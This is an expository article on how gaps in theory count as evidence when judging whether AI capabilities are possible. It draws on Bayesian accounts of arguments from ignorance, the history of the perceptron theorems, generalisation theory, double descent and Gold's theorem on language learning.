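# Reasoning from incomplete theory when judging whether an AI capability is possible

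## How a gap in theory can count as evidence

Engineers have often built artificial intelligence (AI) systems before anyone had a theory of how they work. Researchers can measure what an existing system does, but no accepted theory lets them predict which abilities a larger or differently trained system will have. People who argue about what AI can become therefore treat the gaps in theory as evidence. Some expect a capability because no known law or theorem excludes it. Others doubt it because nobody can explain how it would arise, or because they think a theorem does exclude it. People argue most intensely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but they make the same kinds of arguments about narrower abilities, such as learning grammar from text.

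Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an argument from ignorance. It concludes that a claim must be true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved or explained it. Logic textbooks list it as a fallacy, but a newer literature, much of it by psychologists and philosophers who work with probability, treats it as an ordinary argument that may be strong or weak. On this view, its strength depends largely on how likely people were to have found the missing proof or explanation by now if it existed.

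### Three claims that share the word "possible"

A capability is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of nature exclude it, regardless of method, resources or date. An actual example, called an existence proof, is enough to show this. The human brain is an existence proof for much of what people do with their minds, since it is a physical object that holds conversations and proves theorems. Saying that a capability is possible with a given method is a stronger claim. It means that a named approach, such as training a language model on text, would achieve the capability with resources that somebody could get. A forecast that the capability is likely by some date adds a further claim about money, effort and time.

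Three publications from 2026 show how easily these claims can fail to address each other. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes a claim about methods. It argues that no single advance in the design of AI systems can produce AGI, because general intelligence depends on constraints at several levels of description, and progress at one level is not by itself progress at the others. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, discuss dates, and think AGI may come within reach in the next decade or less. A reader could accept both of the last two claims, since several advances might arrive within ten years. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they argue that nobody can obtain a model of the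 brain's workings, not that those workings would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Replying that the brain is only physics therefore does not rebut their argument, because they already accept that.

The difference matters for forecasts. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a capability is possible in principle, gives a particular method a 50% chance of reaching it if it is possible, and gives that method a 40% chance of reaching it by 2035 if the method works at all. The overall chance that the method reaches the capability by 2035 is then 19%. Complete certainty that the capability is possible in principle would raise this only to 20%. A correct argument that nothing in nature forbids a capability may therefore barely change a forecast, while a sound proof that the capability is impossible in principle would reduce the forecast to zero.

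### The method most of the arguments are about

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. To train the network, engineers give it many examples with known answers and use a loss function to measure its average error. An algorithm then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Modern training runs repeat this step many times.

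A language model is first trained to predict text. Engineers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, or on problems whose answers a program can check.

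Loss measures how well a model predicts, and does not by itself show which tasks the model can do. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, SWE-bench, has 2,294 software problems from real open-source projects, and counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Benchmark scores can be too low or too high. Landgrebe and Smith cite an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. It covered 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, all from a human-checked part of SWE-bench. The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which inflates scores.

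Theory covers only parts of this process. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that this proves only that suitable weights exist, and leaves open whether training on finite data will ever find them. They add that a low training loss doesn't guarantee good performance on new data from a different source. But lacking a proof that a method will work is weaker than having a proof that it will fail. An impossibility theorem proves failure only for systems that meet its assumptions. People have read such results too broadly, most famously the 1969 theorem about perceptrons, an early type of neural network.

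Two more ideas explain why a correct theorem may matter little in practice. The first is inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to select some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Given the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the outputs 2, 4 and 6, a method biased towards straight lines predicts 8 for the input 4. The formula 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits the same three points but predicts 14. So a learner may still get the answer right even when there is a proof that the data alone do not determine it.

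A worst-case result is a theorem about the hardest instance of a problem. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, can need about 500 billion comparisons for a million items if they are arranged as awkwardly as possible, but it needs only about 25 million if they are in random order. Someone who knew only the worst case would conclude that the method was useless.

### Four arguments from incomplete theory

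Most of the arguments about AI capabilities that turn on the state of theory take one of these forms.

- Nothing rules it out. Genewein and colleagues write that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI progress will keep accelerating over the next few years.
- Nobody can explain how it would work. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss the simulation of a brain from physics partly because nobody has a model of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles or a way to measure their starting state.
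- A theorem forbids it. Landgrebe and Smith also call AGI mathematically impossible, on the ground that human intelligence comes from a kind of system that mathematics cannot adequately model.
- An unexplained trend will continue. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth in computing power per dollar (1.5 times), in spending (2.5 times) and in the efficiency of algorithms (3 times), round the product down to 10, and ask what follows if ten more years of this bring a ten-billion-fold increase.

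Genewein and colleagues present the ten years of growth as an assumption and stress how uncertain each factor is. Their "cannot be ruled out" is a modest claim, but a reader who takes it as a reason to expect the acceleration is making an argument from ignorance.

An appeal to a theorem rests on a proof, which is positive evidence, so the dispute is over whether the theorem's assumptions fit the system in question. An appeal to a trend rests partly on past measurements and partly on the absence of any known reason for the pattern to stop. The main example in AI is scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's loss falls as the model grows. The other two arguments, "nothing rules it out" and "nobody can explain how", rest entirely on a gap in theory.

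### When ignorance is a good reason

When John Locke gave the argument from ignorance its Latin name in 1690, he was describing a different tactic, in which a debater requires an opponent either to accept the proof on offer or to produce a better one (Hinton 2018, *On Arguments from Ignorance*). People still do this in arguments about AI when they say "then tell me what would stop it". How strongly an opponent's failure to answer counts as evidence depends on whether they should have been able to answer.

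The modern version depends on a similar condition, which the arguer usually leaves out. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton (1995) treated the argument as respectable in some settings and fallacious in others. His basic scheme is that if A were true, people would know it, and they do not know it, so A is not true. For example, if a railway timetable does not list Hatfield among the stops of the 13:00 from London to Newcastle, the train does not stop there, because the timetable includes every stop. Philosophers call such a source epistemically closed. Aristotle's surviving works are not closed in this way. Some of his writings are lost, so a topic's absence from the rest is poor evidence that he never discussed it. The published theorems about neural networks look much more like Aristotle's surviving works than like the timetable.

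Hinton prefers a softer premise, that it is reasonable to expect reliable evidence to be available to us if the claim were true. This is easier to satisfy, and it directs disagreement to the right question, whether that expectation is reasonable. The probabilistic account adds a way to measure how reasonable it is, which Hinton's premise lacks. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, proposed that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the approach to other supposed fallacies and found that their strength also varies with content. A Bayesian treats belief as a probability and revises it according to how probable the evidence would be under each rival hypothesis.

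*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares two arguments. One is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The other is that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The second sounds much better because drug trials are fairly good at finding side effects, while nobody has a test that would detect ghosts. The claim that ghosts exist also starts from a very low probability. Some philosophers say instead that the ghost argument wrongly shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this only labels the argument as weak, because if the lack of disproof were good evidence, offering it would meet the burden.

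Negative evidence tends to be weaker than positive evidence. For example, a test might catch 60% of toxic drugs and clear 95% of safe ones. If a drug is equally likely to be toxic or safe before testing, a positive result raises the probability that it is toxic to 92%, but a clean result raises the probability that it is safe only to 70%.

Hahn and colleagues also checked whether ordinary judgement follows this pattern. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues and asked how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Positive arguments scored slightly higher than negative ones (4.53 against 4.27), but the reliability of the source made a much larger difference (5.58 for reliable sources against 3.21 for unreliable ones). In a second experiment, 72 students rated arguments that included the form "nothing denies it, so it is so", which is the same as arguing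 from "nothing rules it out". Inferring that a library book is there because the catalogue does not list it as missing scored 6.16. Inferring that it is missing because the catalogue does not list it as there scored 4.0. These ratings measure what students find convincing and cannot show that the students were right, but they do count against the idea that people reject this form of argument as such.

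The motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false as a general rule. Stephens (2011) gives a short proof in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. If an observation is more probable when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, then looking for it and failing to find it must lower the probability of the hypothesis. Stephens notes that the philosopher Elliott Sober also used a probabilistic framework in debates over fossils. A missing fossil counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made finding one more likely.

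The proof has conditions that also apply to AI. Somebody must have looked, because an absence of bear tracks around a cabin means nothing if nobody went outside. The arguer must also take into account everything else he or she knows. If a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is no longer evidence that no bear came. In much the same way, a company's secrecy about its research weakens the claim that nobody knows how to build something. The proof also gives only the direction in which the probability changes, and the change may be tiny.

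Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the deep past use absent evidence even where they had little hope of finding any, and suggests that its value there is practical because it helps them investigate related hypotheses. The objection works against anyone who requires the evidence to have been highly expected. Stephens requires only that it be somewhat more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, so a poor fossil record can still slightly favor one of them. Brewer's suggestion is still useful in AI, because asking why nobody has found a barrier can be more productive than counting the failure to find one as evidence for one side.

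Ignorance can also give people a reason to act that has little to do with what they believe. Walton classed the rule that a person who does not know whether a gun is loaded should treat it as loaded as an argument from ignorance. Hinton disagrees, and seems right to, because the person has no reason to think the gun *is* loaded, only a reason to act as though it might be. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* takes a broader view, and holds that some arguments from ignorance are good even when people would not necessarily know if the claim were true. Whatever one calls the gun rule, a developer can take precautions against a capability that nobody has ruled out without claiming that it is likely.

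### Putting numbers on silence

Hahn and colleagues give an example about a staff picnic that closely fits the AI question. The organiser reports that Smith has not said he isn't coming. This is no evidence either way if nobody has replied yet, but it means Smith is coming if everybody has. Suppose 80% of the staff have replied, Smith is as prompt as the rest, and the odds beforehand were even. If Smith meant to stay away, there was only a 20% chance that he would not have said so by now. If he meant to come, that chance was 100%. The absence of a refusal is therefore five times as probable if he is coming as if he isn't. This likelihood ratio of five turns even odds into five to one, or an 83% chance that he is coming.

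Now replace Smith's refusal with a proof that some AI capability is out of reach. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that the capability is possible in whichever sense is at issue. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that researchers would by now have proved a barrier if one exists. Nobody can prove a barrier that does not exist, so the silence is certain if the capability is possible, and has probability 1 − d if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − d), and the new probability that the capability is possible is

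p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If the starting probability that the capability is possible is 50%, it rises to 83% when d is 0.8, as with Smith, but only to 53% when d is 0.1. Two people can therefore both truthfully say that no known theory rules the capability out, even though one has a substantial argument and the other has almost none.

d is easy to overestimate. A method can fail for reasons that may never yield a theorem, such as when the data run out, the method costs too much, or training settles on a poor solution. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a barrier, if there is one, is of a kind that anyone could prove, and even a generous 80% chance that researchers would have found the proof in that case. Then d is 0.24, and a 50% probability that the capability is possible rises only to 57%.

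A long search that finds nothing is also evidence that the question is hard. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) analyses this for theories such as string theory, which physicists cannot yet test but some trust partly because nobody has found an alternative. The paper proves that, on fairly weak assumptions, failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory fits all past and future observations. But the failure also raises the probability that the problem is too difficult for present-day science, possibly by more.

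The same thing happens with barriers. Suppose researchers initially put the probability that a capability is possible at 20%, and think barriers of the relevant kind are equally likely to be easy to prove (d = 0.8) or hard to prove (d = 0.1). If they search and find no barrier, the probability that the capability is possible rises from 20% to 31%, and the probability that such barriers are hard to prove rises from 50% to 72%. In percentage points, the search changes their estimate of how limited their tools are more than their estimate of whether the capability is possible.

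The sceptic's argument that nobody has explained how a capability could arise works the same way with the sides exchanged. Let e be the chance that researchers would have found an explanation by now if the capability were possible. Nobody can correctly explain how an impossible thing works, so the lack of an explanation favours "impossible" by a factor of 1/(1 − e). If the probability that the capability is possible starts at 50%, it falls to 17% when e is 0.8 and to 47% when e is 0.1.

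| Chance that the missing result would have appeared by now | "Possible" after no proof of a barrier, from 50% | The same, from 10% | "Possible" after no explanation, from 50% | The same, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 11% | 47% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 33% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 36% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 69% | 5% | under 1% |

In some fields e is plainly low. Bayer was selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it works until 1971. During those seven decades, the lack of an explanation was no reason to doubt that aspirin relieved pain, because people could take it and see that it did. A missing explanation is stronger evidence against something that doesn't exist yet, but how much stronger depends on whether explanations in that field usually come before working examples or after them.

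Often, nobody has proved a barrier and nobody has explained how the capability would arise. The combined likelihood ratio in favour of "possible" is then (1 − e)/(1 − d). If the two detection probabilities are equal, the starting probability doesn't change. If d is 0.3 and e is 0.1, a starting probability of 50% rises to 56%, and if the two values are swapped, it falls to 44%. An optimist and a sceptic who agree on every published result can therefore end up on opposite sides of 50% because the optimist thinks a barrier would have been easier to prove, while the sceptic thinks an explanation would have been easier to find.

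People seldom state their assumptions about how likely a search was to have succeeded by now. Genewein and colleagues say that further acceleration "cannot be ruled out", but they don't estimate how likely anyone was to have found a decisive obstacle by now. Landgrebe and Smith write of the brain that "We do not have such models", but they don't estimate how likely neuroscientists were to have such models by 2026 if they were obtainable. They go on to argue that nobody could ever obtain them, which is a claim about a barrier and needs its own proof. Estimating either probability would require finding out who had looked, for how long and with what tools, and how often similar searches had succeeded when there was something to find.

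## What theory said about neural networks before they worked

People have twice drawn pessimistic conclusions about neural networks from correct mathematics. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that a simple kind of network cannot make certain distinctions, and guessed that networks with more layers would be a dead end. Later, the standard theory of learning from data seemed to imply that large networks would memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones. Both kinds of network turned out to work, and theorists are still trying to explain why.

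### The theorems about perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958 as a machine that learns to recognise patterns. It has a grid of input points, called the retina, and a layer of association units. Each association unit takes input from some of the points and outputs 1 or 0 according to a fixed rule. An output unit multiplies each of these values by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only these weights. According to Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 input points, 512 association units and 8 output units, and each association unit could take input from no more than 40 points.

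Rosenblatt's group had a theorem that if some setting of the weights performs a task, the perceptron's training procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky and Papert replied that this guarantees very little, because a machine that tried every setting in turn would also succeed eventually. They wanted to know which tasks have a suitable setting. The question is trivial if an association unit can receive input from the whole retina, since a single unit could then do the whole task. They therefore restricted each unit's inputs, and called the largest number of retinal points connected to any one unit the order of the perceptron.

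The smallest interesting task is exclusive-or, in which the output unit should fire if exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ, and suppose the inputs go straight to the output unit. The four cases require:

- both inputs off, no firing: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, firing: w₁ > θ
- only the second on, firing: w₂ > θ
- both on, no firing: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all the lines.

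One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. If each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, the output unit receives 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires only when exactly one input is on. Olazaran notes that researchers already knew in the early 1960s that hidden units could overcome such limits, but they lacked a good procedure for training them.

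Parity extends exclusive-or to the whole retina: the perceptron must compute whether the number of active points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that at least one association unit must then depend on every point, however large the retina. Because parity depends only on how many points are active, not on which ones, averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the points does not change the answers. The weighted total then becomes a polynomial in the number of active points, with degree at most the order of the perceptron. On a retina of n points, this polynomial must be below the threshold for 0 active points, above it for 1, below it for 2, and so on up to n. It must therefore cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so the order must be at least n. For exclusive-or, n is 2, and a perceptron of order 1 would give a straight line, which cannot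 cross the threshold twice.

Their other main example was connectedness, or whether all parts of a figure join up. A long figure in two separate pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end joins the pieces, but both changes together leave it in two pieces again. If no association unit receives input from both ends, the two changes add separately to the weighted total. Each change alone must raise the total above the threshold for the perceptron to answer correctly, so both together raise it even higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Limiting the number of points each unit receives input from, instead of the distance between them, doesn't solve the problem. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, connectedness requires units that each receive input from many hundreds of points.

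Rosenblatt's colleague David Block accepted the mathematics but questioned its importance in a 1970 review. He pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots, and that Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception. This is a fair reply about brains but a weaker defence of perceptrons as practical machines, because an ordinary computer program can easily check both parity and connectedness.

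### The guess about many layers

Minsky and Papert's proofs covered perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights and restricted association units. They offered only an opinion about networks with more layers. They listed the virtues of the simple perceptron, such as its learning theorem, and wrote that there was "no reason to suppose" any of these would carry over. In a passage Olazaran quotes from the end of the book, they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".

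Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and similar machines, and reported that the results were generally disappointing. The machines did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems became harder, and making them larger seldom helped much. The book also proved that for some tasks the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows faster than exponentially with the number of input points, so a perceptron might be able to do a task in theory even though no physical device could store its weights.

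But Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, gives a reason to distrust the guess about networks with many layers. He and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for years and should have had excellent intuitions about them. When they tried to prove those intuitions, they sometimes needed years to find out whether one was true or seriously flawed. If their intuitions about the simplest network were this unreliable, their intuition about a much more complicated one was weak evidence.

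The missing training procedure was backpropagation, the algorithm now used to calculate how each weight in a network affects its error. It works backwards from the output through the layers using the chain rule, which requires units whose output varies smoothly. A threshold unit either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change to one of its weights usually leaves the output unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Researchers who kept to threshold units could easily have missed backpropagation, even with a hundred groups searching. The failure to find a method by 1969 was therefore only modest evidence that none existed.

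Paul Werbos described applying backpropagation to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986. They conceded that it was not guaranteed to solve every solvable problem, but reported that it found a solution in nearly every case they tried. Minsky and Papert had imagined that research on many-layered machines might produce either a powerful convergence theorem or a deep reason why nobody could find one, but it produced a method that worked without the theorem.

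In 1986 it was still reasonable to doubt how far backpropagation would go. Papert describes a network from that period that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training cycles, and asks whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. In the 1988 edition of their book, he and Minsky predicted that networks trained this way would not scale to large problems, because training would be slow, would need enormous weights and would get stuck in poor solutions. Developers have since used backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, so this second prediction also failed.

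O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the word "sterile" part of "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That seems too harsh on the book, which presented the judgement as intuition and invited others to test it. Whether the misjudgement did much harm depends on how much research it prevented.

### How far the book caused the loss of interest

Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". But according to Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, neural network research was already in crisis by 1965 or 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to signal processing, where its methods were doing well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute switched from neural networks to robotics when its funding ran out in 1966.

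When the book came out, only Rosenblatt's group was still working on perceptrons, and it was short of money. Its main supporter, the Office of Naval Research, offered grants of around $40,000 to $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give hundreds of thousands or millions, but it had chosen to fund symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

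Olazaran calls the book the "last push", though its main arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s and probably contributed to the earlier crisis. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official reading of the debate, that researchers had to abandon neural networks altogether, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. Papert partly agrees. He admits to some hostility towards perceptron research and its funding, but says that more than half the book was about things perceptrons *can* do, and that researchers looking for one universal mechanism were bound to read it as proof that neural networks were bad at everything. Olazaran points out that Papert had an interest in saying this by 1988, when neural networks were popular again.

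Olazaran also holds that nothing in the book's case was "necessarily compelling". This is hard to accept for exclusive-or, where the derivation leaves no room for interpretation. But Olazaran is right about networks with several layers, where Block's optimism and Minsky and Papert's pessimism were both guesses. People treated the pessimistic guess as settled because it appeared in the same book as the theorems.

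### Why the guarantees became empty

Once people could train networks with many layers, theorists began to worry that networks had too much power rather than too little. In a 1990 paper that Olazaran quotes, Widrow and Michael Lehr had already written that a single unit's inability to compute every function, long a criticism, was "in a sense a strength". They argued that limited capacity helps a network to generalise, meaning to do well on examples it has not seen. They added that anyone who only wanted to store the training examples could use a look-up table.

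Classical learning theory makes this idea precise. If 1,000 people with no skill each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. Choosing the best of many candidates makes luck look like ability, and the more candidates there are, the more data one needs to tell the two apart. Training a network also means choosing from many candidates, one for each possible setting of the weights.

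A standard result gives the size of the problem. If a learner chooses from N possible functions using n independent examples, then with 95% probability every one of those functions satisfies

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((ln N + 3) / 2n).

The 3 comes from the choice of 95%. For a model with 100 weights, each stored in 32 bits, N is at most 2³²⁰⁰. With 50,000 examples the last term is then about 0.15, so a model that makes no errors in training will get at most about 15% of new examples wrong. For a network with 1.65 million weights and the same 50,000 examples, the last term is about 19. The formula then guarantees an error rate of at most 1,900%, which is always true because no error rate can exceed 100%. More refined versions measure a network's capacity differently, for instance by the size of the largest set of examples that it can label in every possible way. For networks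 with many more weights than examples, these standard versions usually give empty guarantees too.

An empty guarantee doesn't predict failure, but people took it as a warning because it agreed with long experience of smaller models. A curve with enough adjustable parameters will pass through every point in a noisy data set but swing wildly between them. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they taught that a model's error on new data first falls and then rises as the model grows. In the 2009 edition of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman warned students that a model with no training error has overfitted and will typically do poorly on new data.

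### Networks that can memorise noise

Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues tested this directly in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016). They first trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, using the correct labels. Then they replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck", and trained the same network again.

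| Training labels | Measures against overfitting | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 100% | 89% |
| Correct | No | 100% | 86% |
| Random | No | 100% | 10% |

The network memorised 50,000 meaningless labels perfectly. It then labelled 10% of the test images correctly, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95% training accuracy on random labels. When the labels were correct, removing the usual measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, lowered test accuracy by only about three percentage points, so those measures cannot be the main reason for the good results.

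The experiment also shows that the empty guarantee had little value as a warning. The formula depends on the number of weights, the number of examples and the training error, which were all the same for correct and random labels. It therefore gave the same figure, 1,900%, for a network that got 86% of new images right and for one that got 10% right. That is a likelihood ratio of one, so the guarantee should not have changed anyone's mind about whether a network would work. But the theorists were right not to offer a better guarantee based only on that network's size and training error, because it would have been false for random labels. Any useful guarantee has to take account of the data or of which solution the training procedure selects.

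This mistake differs from the one about perceptrons, in which readers extended the theorems to machines outside the narrow class they cover. The formula for generalisation does apply to large networks, but it doesn't show whether they succeed. The lack of a better guarantee would be strong evidence against these networks only if methods that work usually came with one, and in this field they usually don't.

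### Error that falls, rises and falls again

The fear of overfitting also rested on experience, but that experience covered only part of the range of model sizes. In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias-Variance Trade-Off* (2019), Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu and colleagues trained models of increasing size and measured their error on new data. In one experiment, they trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for each image, so it had 40,000 numbers to match. Test error peaked when the network had about 40,000 weights, roughly the size at which it could first fit the training data exactly. Beyond that size the error fell again, a pattern they called double descent.

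Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They varied the width of a standard image network and trained it on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. As the network grew, test error fell, rose to a peak near the size at which the network could just fit the training set, and then fell again. Extra training data can move the peak to a larger network size, so more data increased test error for some networks near the peak.

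The usual explanation is inductive bias. A model only just large enough to fit the data has almost no alternative ways to fit it, so matching every wrong label distorts the function it learns. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one with small weights that changes smoothly between the examples. The textbook advice was sound for models below the peak, where statisticians had most of their experience, but wrong as a forecast for models far above it. The peak is much clearer when some labels are wrong, and it may not appear at all with clean data and good measures against overfitting.

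### Where the theory stands in 2026

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues (2026) say they think a theory is emerging that will resemble mechanics in physics. It would accurately predict averages and other coarse quantities, whereas classical theory sought guarantees for the worst case. They acknowledge that this theory doesn't exist yet, that "our understanding remains primitive", and that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

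Theorists' best results come from simplified networks. If they remove the nonlinear step from every unit, they can often solve the equations of training exactly, and the solutions show that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. They can also solve extremely wide networks set up so that their weights hardly change during training. They can predict how well these wide networks will do on new data, and their equations reproduce double descent. But these wide networks don't develop new internal features as real ones do, so calculations based on them often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

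Theorists have also explained part of a puzzle about the learning rate, the number η that sets the size of each training step. Suppose the loss is a simple bowl, cx²/2, where c is its curvature. One step replaces x with (1 − ηc)x. If c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it, so training should diverge. In experiments that use the whole data set at every step, the curvature of a real network's loss typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, while the loss keeps falling over time. Simon and colleagues report a good explanation of why it stays there, which is that the loss is not a perfect bowl and the oscillations caused by overshooting push the weights towards flatter regions. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

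Some of this theory is already useful. Theorists worked out how training should change as a network gets wider, which lets people tune the learning rate on a small network and use nearly the same value on a large one. The derivation assumes infinite width, though, and does not fully explain how well the method works at the widths people use.

Many problems remain open, including what structure in natural data networks exploit, why some training algorithms beat others, and how to predict the exponents of scaling laws. Another, raised by the random-label experiment, is why a network that could memorise anything learns patterns that hold for new data. Most researchers believe that training favours simple functions, but theorists have made this precise only in specific settings. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method can generalise on arbitrary data, so part of the explanation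 must be the structure of the data.

Simon and colleagues nonetheless expect that a theory of this kind can solve their ten open problems within the next decade, though they call a first-principles account of large language models a "heavy lift" that will take considerable time. A sceptic might say that decades of work would have found a theory by now if there were one. They reply that the earlier search was a poor test, because the most successful networks are recent, some of the regularities that need explaining appeared only with the largest models, and many more people are now looking. This is a good answer today, but if a larger field with better experiments still has no theory in ten or fifteen years, its absence will be stronger evidence against their view than it is now.

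Even the theory these researchers hope for might not settle many arguments about what AI can do. They compare it to physics. They compare the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, which they place farthest from their own work. Researchers could therefore learn to predict a network's loss or its best learning rate long before they can predict which tasks it can do.

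## Whether language can be learned from text alone

Long before engineers trained large networks on text, linguists and philosophers argued about whether anyone could learn a language purely from examples. A theorem from 1967 seemed to show that no learner could. In 2020, two computational linguists argued that a system trained only on text could never learn what the text means. Followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky make nearly the opposite complaint, that language models learn too much, including languages no child could acquire.

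### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold treated a language as a set of sentences and learning as a guessing game. A presenter picks a language from a known class and presents its sentences one at a time. The presenter may use any order and repeat sentences, but must eventually present every one, and never tells the learner which strings are not in the language. The learner guesses the language after each sentence and succeeds if every guess from some point on is correct. Gold called this identification in the limit.

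Suppose the possible sentences are "ha", "ha ha", "ha ha ha" and so on. The class contains every finite set of these sentences, plus the infinite language that contains them all. A learner who always guesses the set of sentences heard so far will identify every finite language but never the infinite one. A learner who always guesses the infinite language has the reverse problem. No learner can do both, because the presenter can use this strategy:

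1. Repeat "ha" until the learner guesses the language whose only sentence is "ha".
2. Add "ha ha", and repeat the two sentences until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two.
3. Carry on in the same way, adding the next longer sentence each time.

If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the presenter stays at that stage forever, and the learner has failed to identify a finite language. If the learner makes every expected guess, all the sentences of the infinite language eventually appear, so that is the language being presented, and the learner never stops changing its guess. Johnson (2004) explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that the same proof works for any class that contains an endless chain of languages, each inside the next, together with the language that combines them all. The context-free languages, which linguists have long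 used as a rough model of phrase structure, form such a class.

### From the theorem to innate grammar

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that children hear too little to work out the grammar they end up with, so they must be born with part of it. Suppose a child wrongly concludes that English allows "Kicked Mary the boy" as well as the usual word order. Every correct English sentence fits this grammar, so hearing more English will never directly contradict it. Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem to be the mathematical form of this puzzle. They reasoned that without limits on the languages a child can consider, nobody could learn a language from correct examples alone. Children do learn, supposedly without useful corrections, so they reasoned that there must be limits, which are probably innate because children need them so early.

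One reply is that the child could notice that nobody says "Kicked Mary the boy". This is a sensible argument from ignorance if such sentences would probably have turned up by now if they were grammatical. But Johnson points out that it answers only the informal puzzle. Gold's theorem covers every possible learner, including those who draw conclusions from what they don't hear. The presenter can hold back any sentence for as long as it takes to mislead the learner, so a sentence's absence doesn't show that it is ungrammatical.

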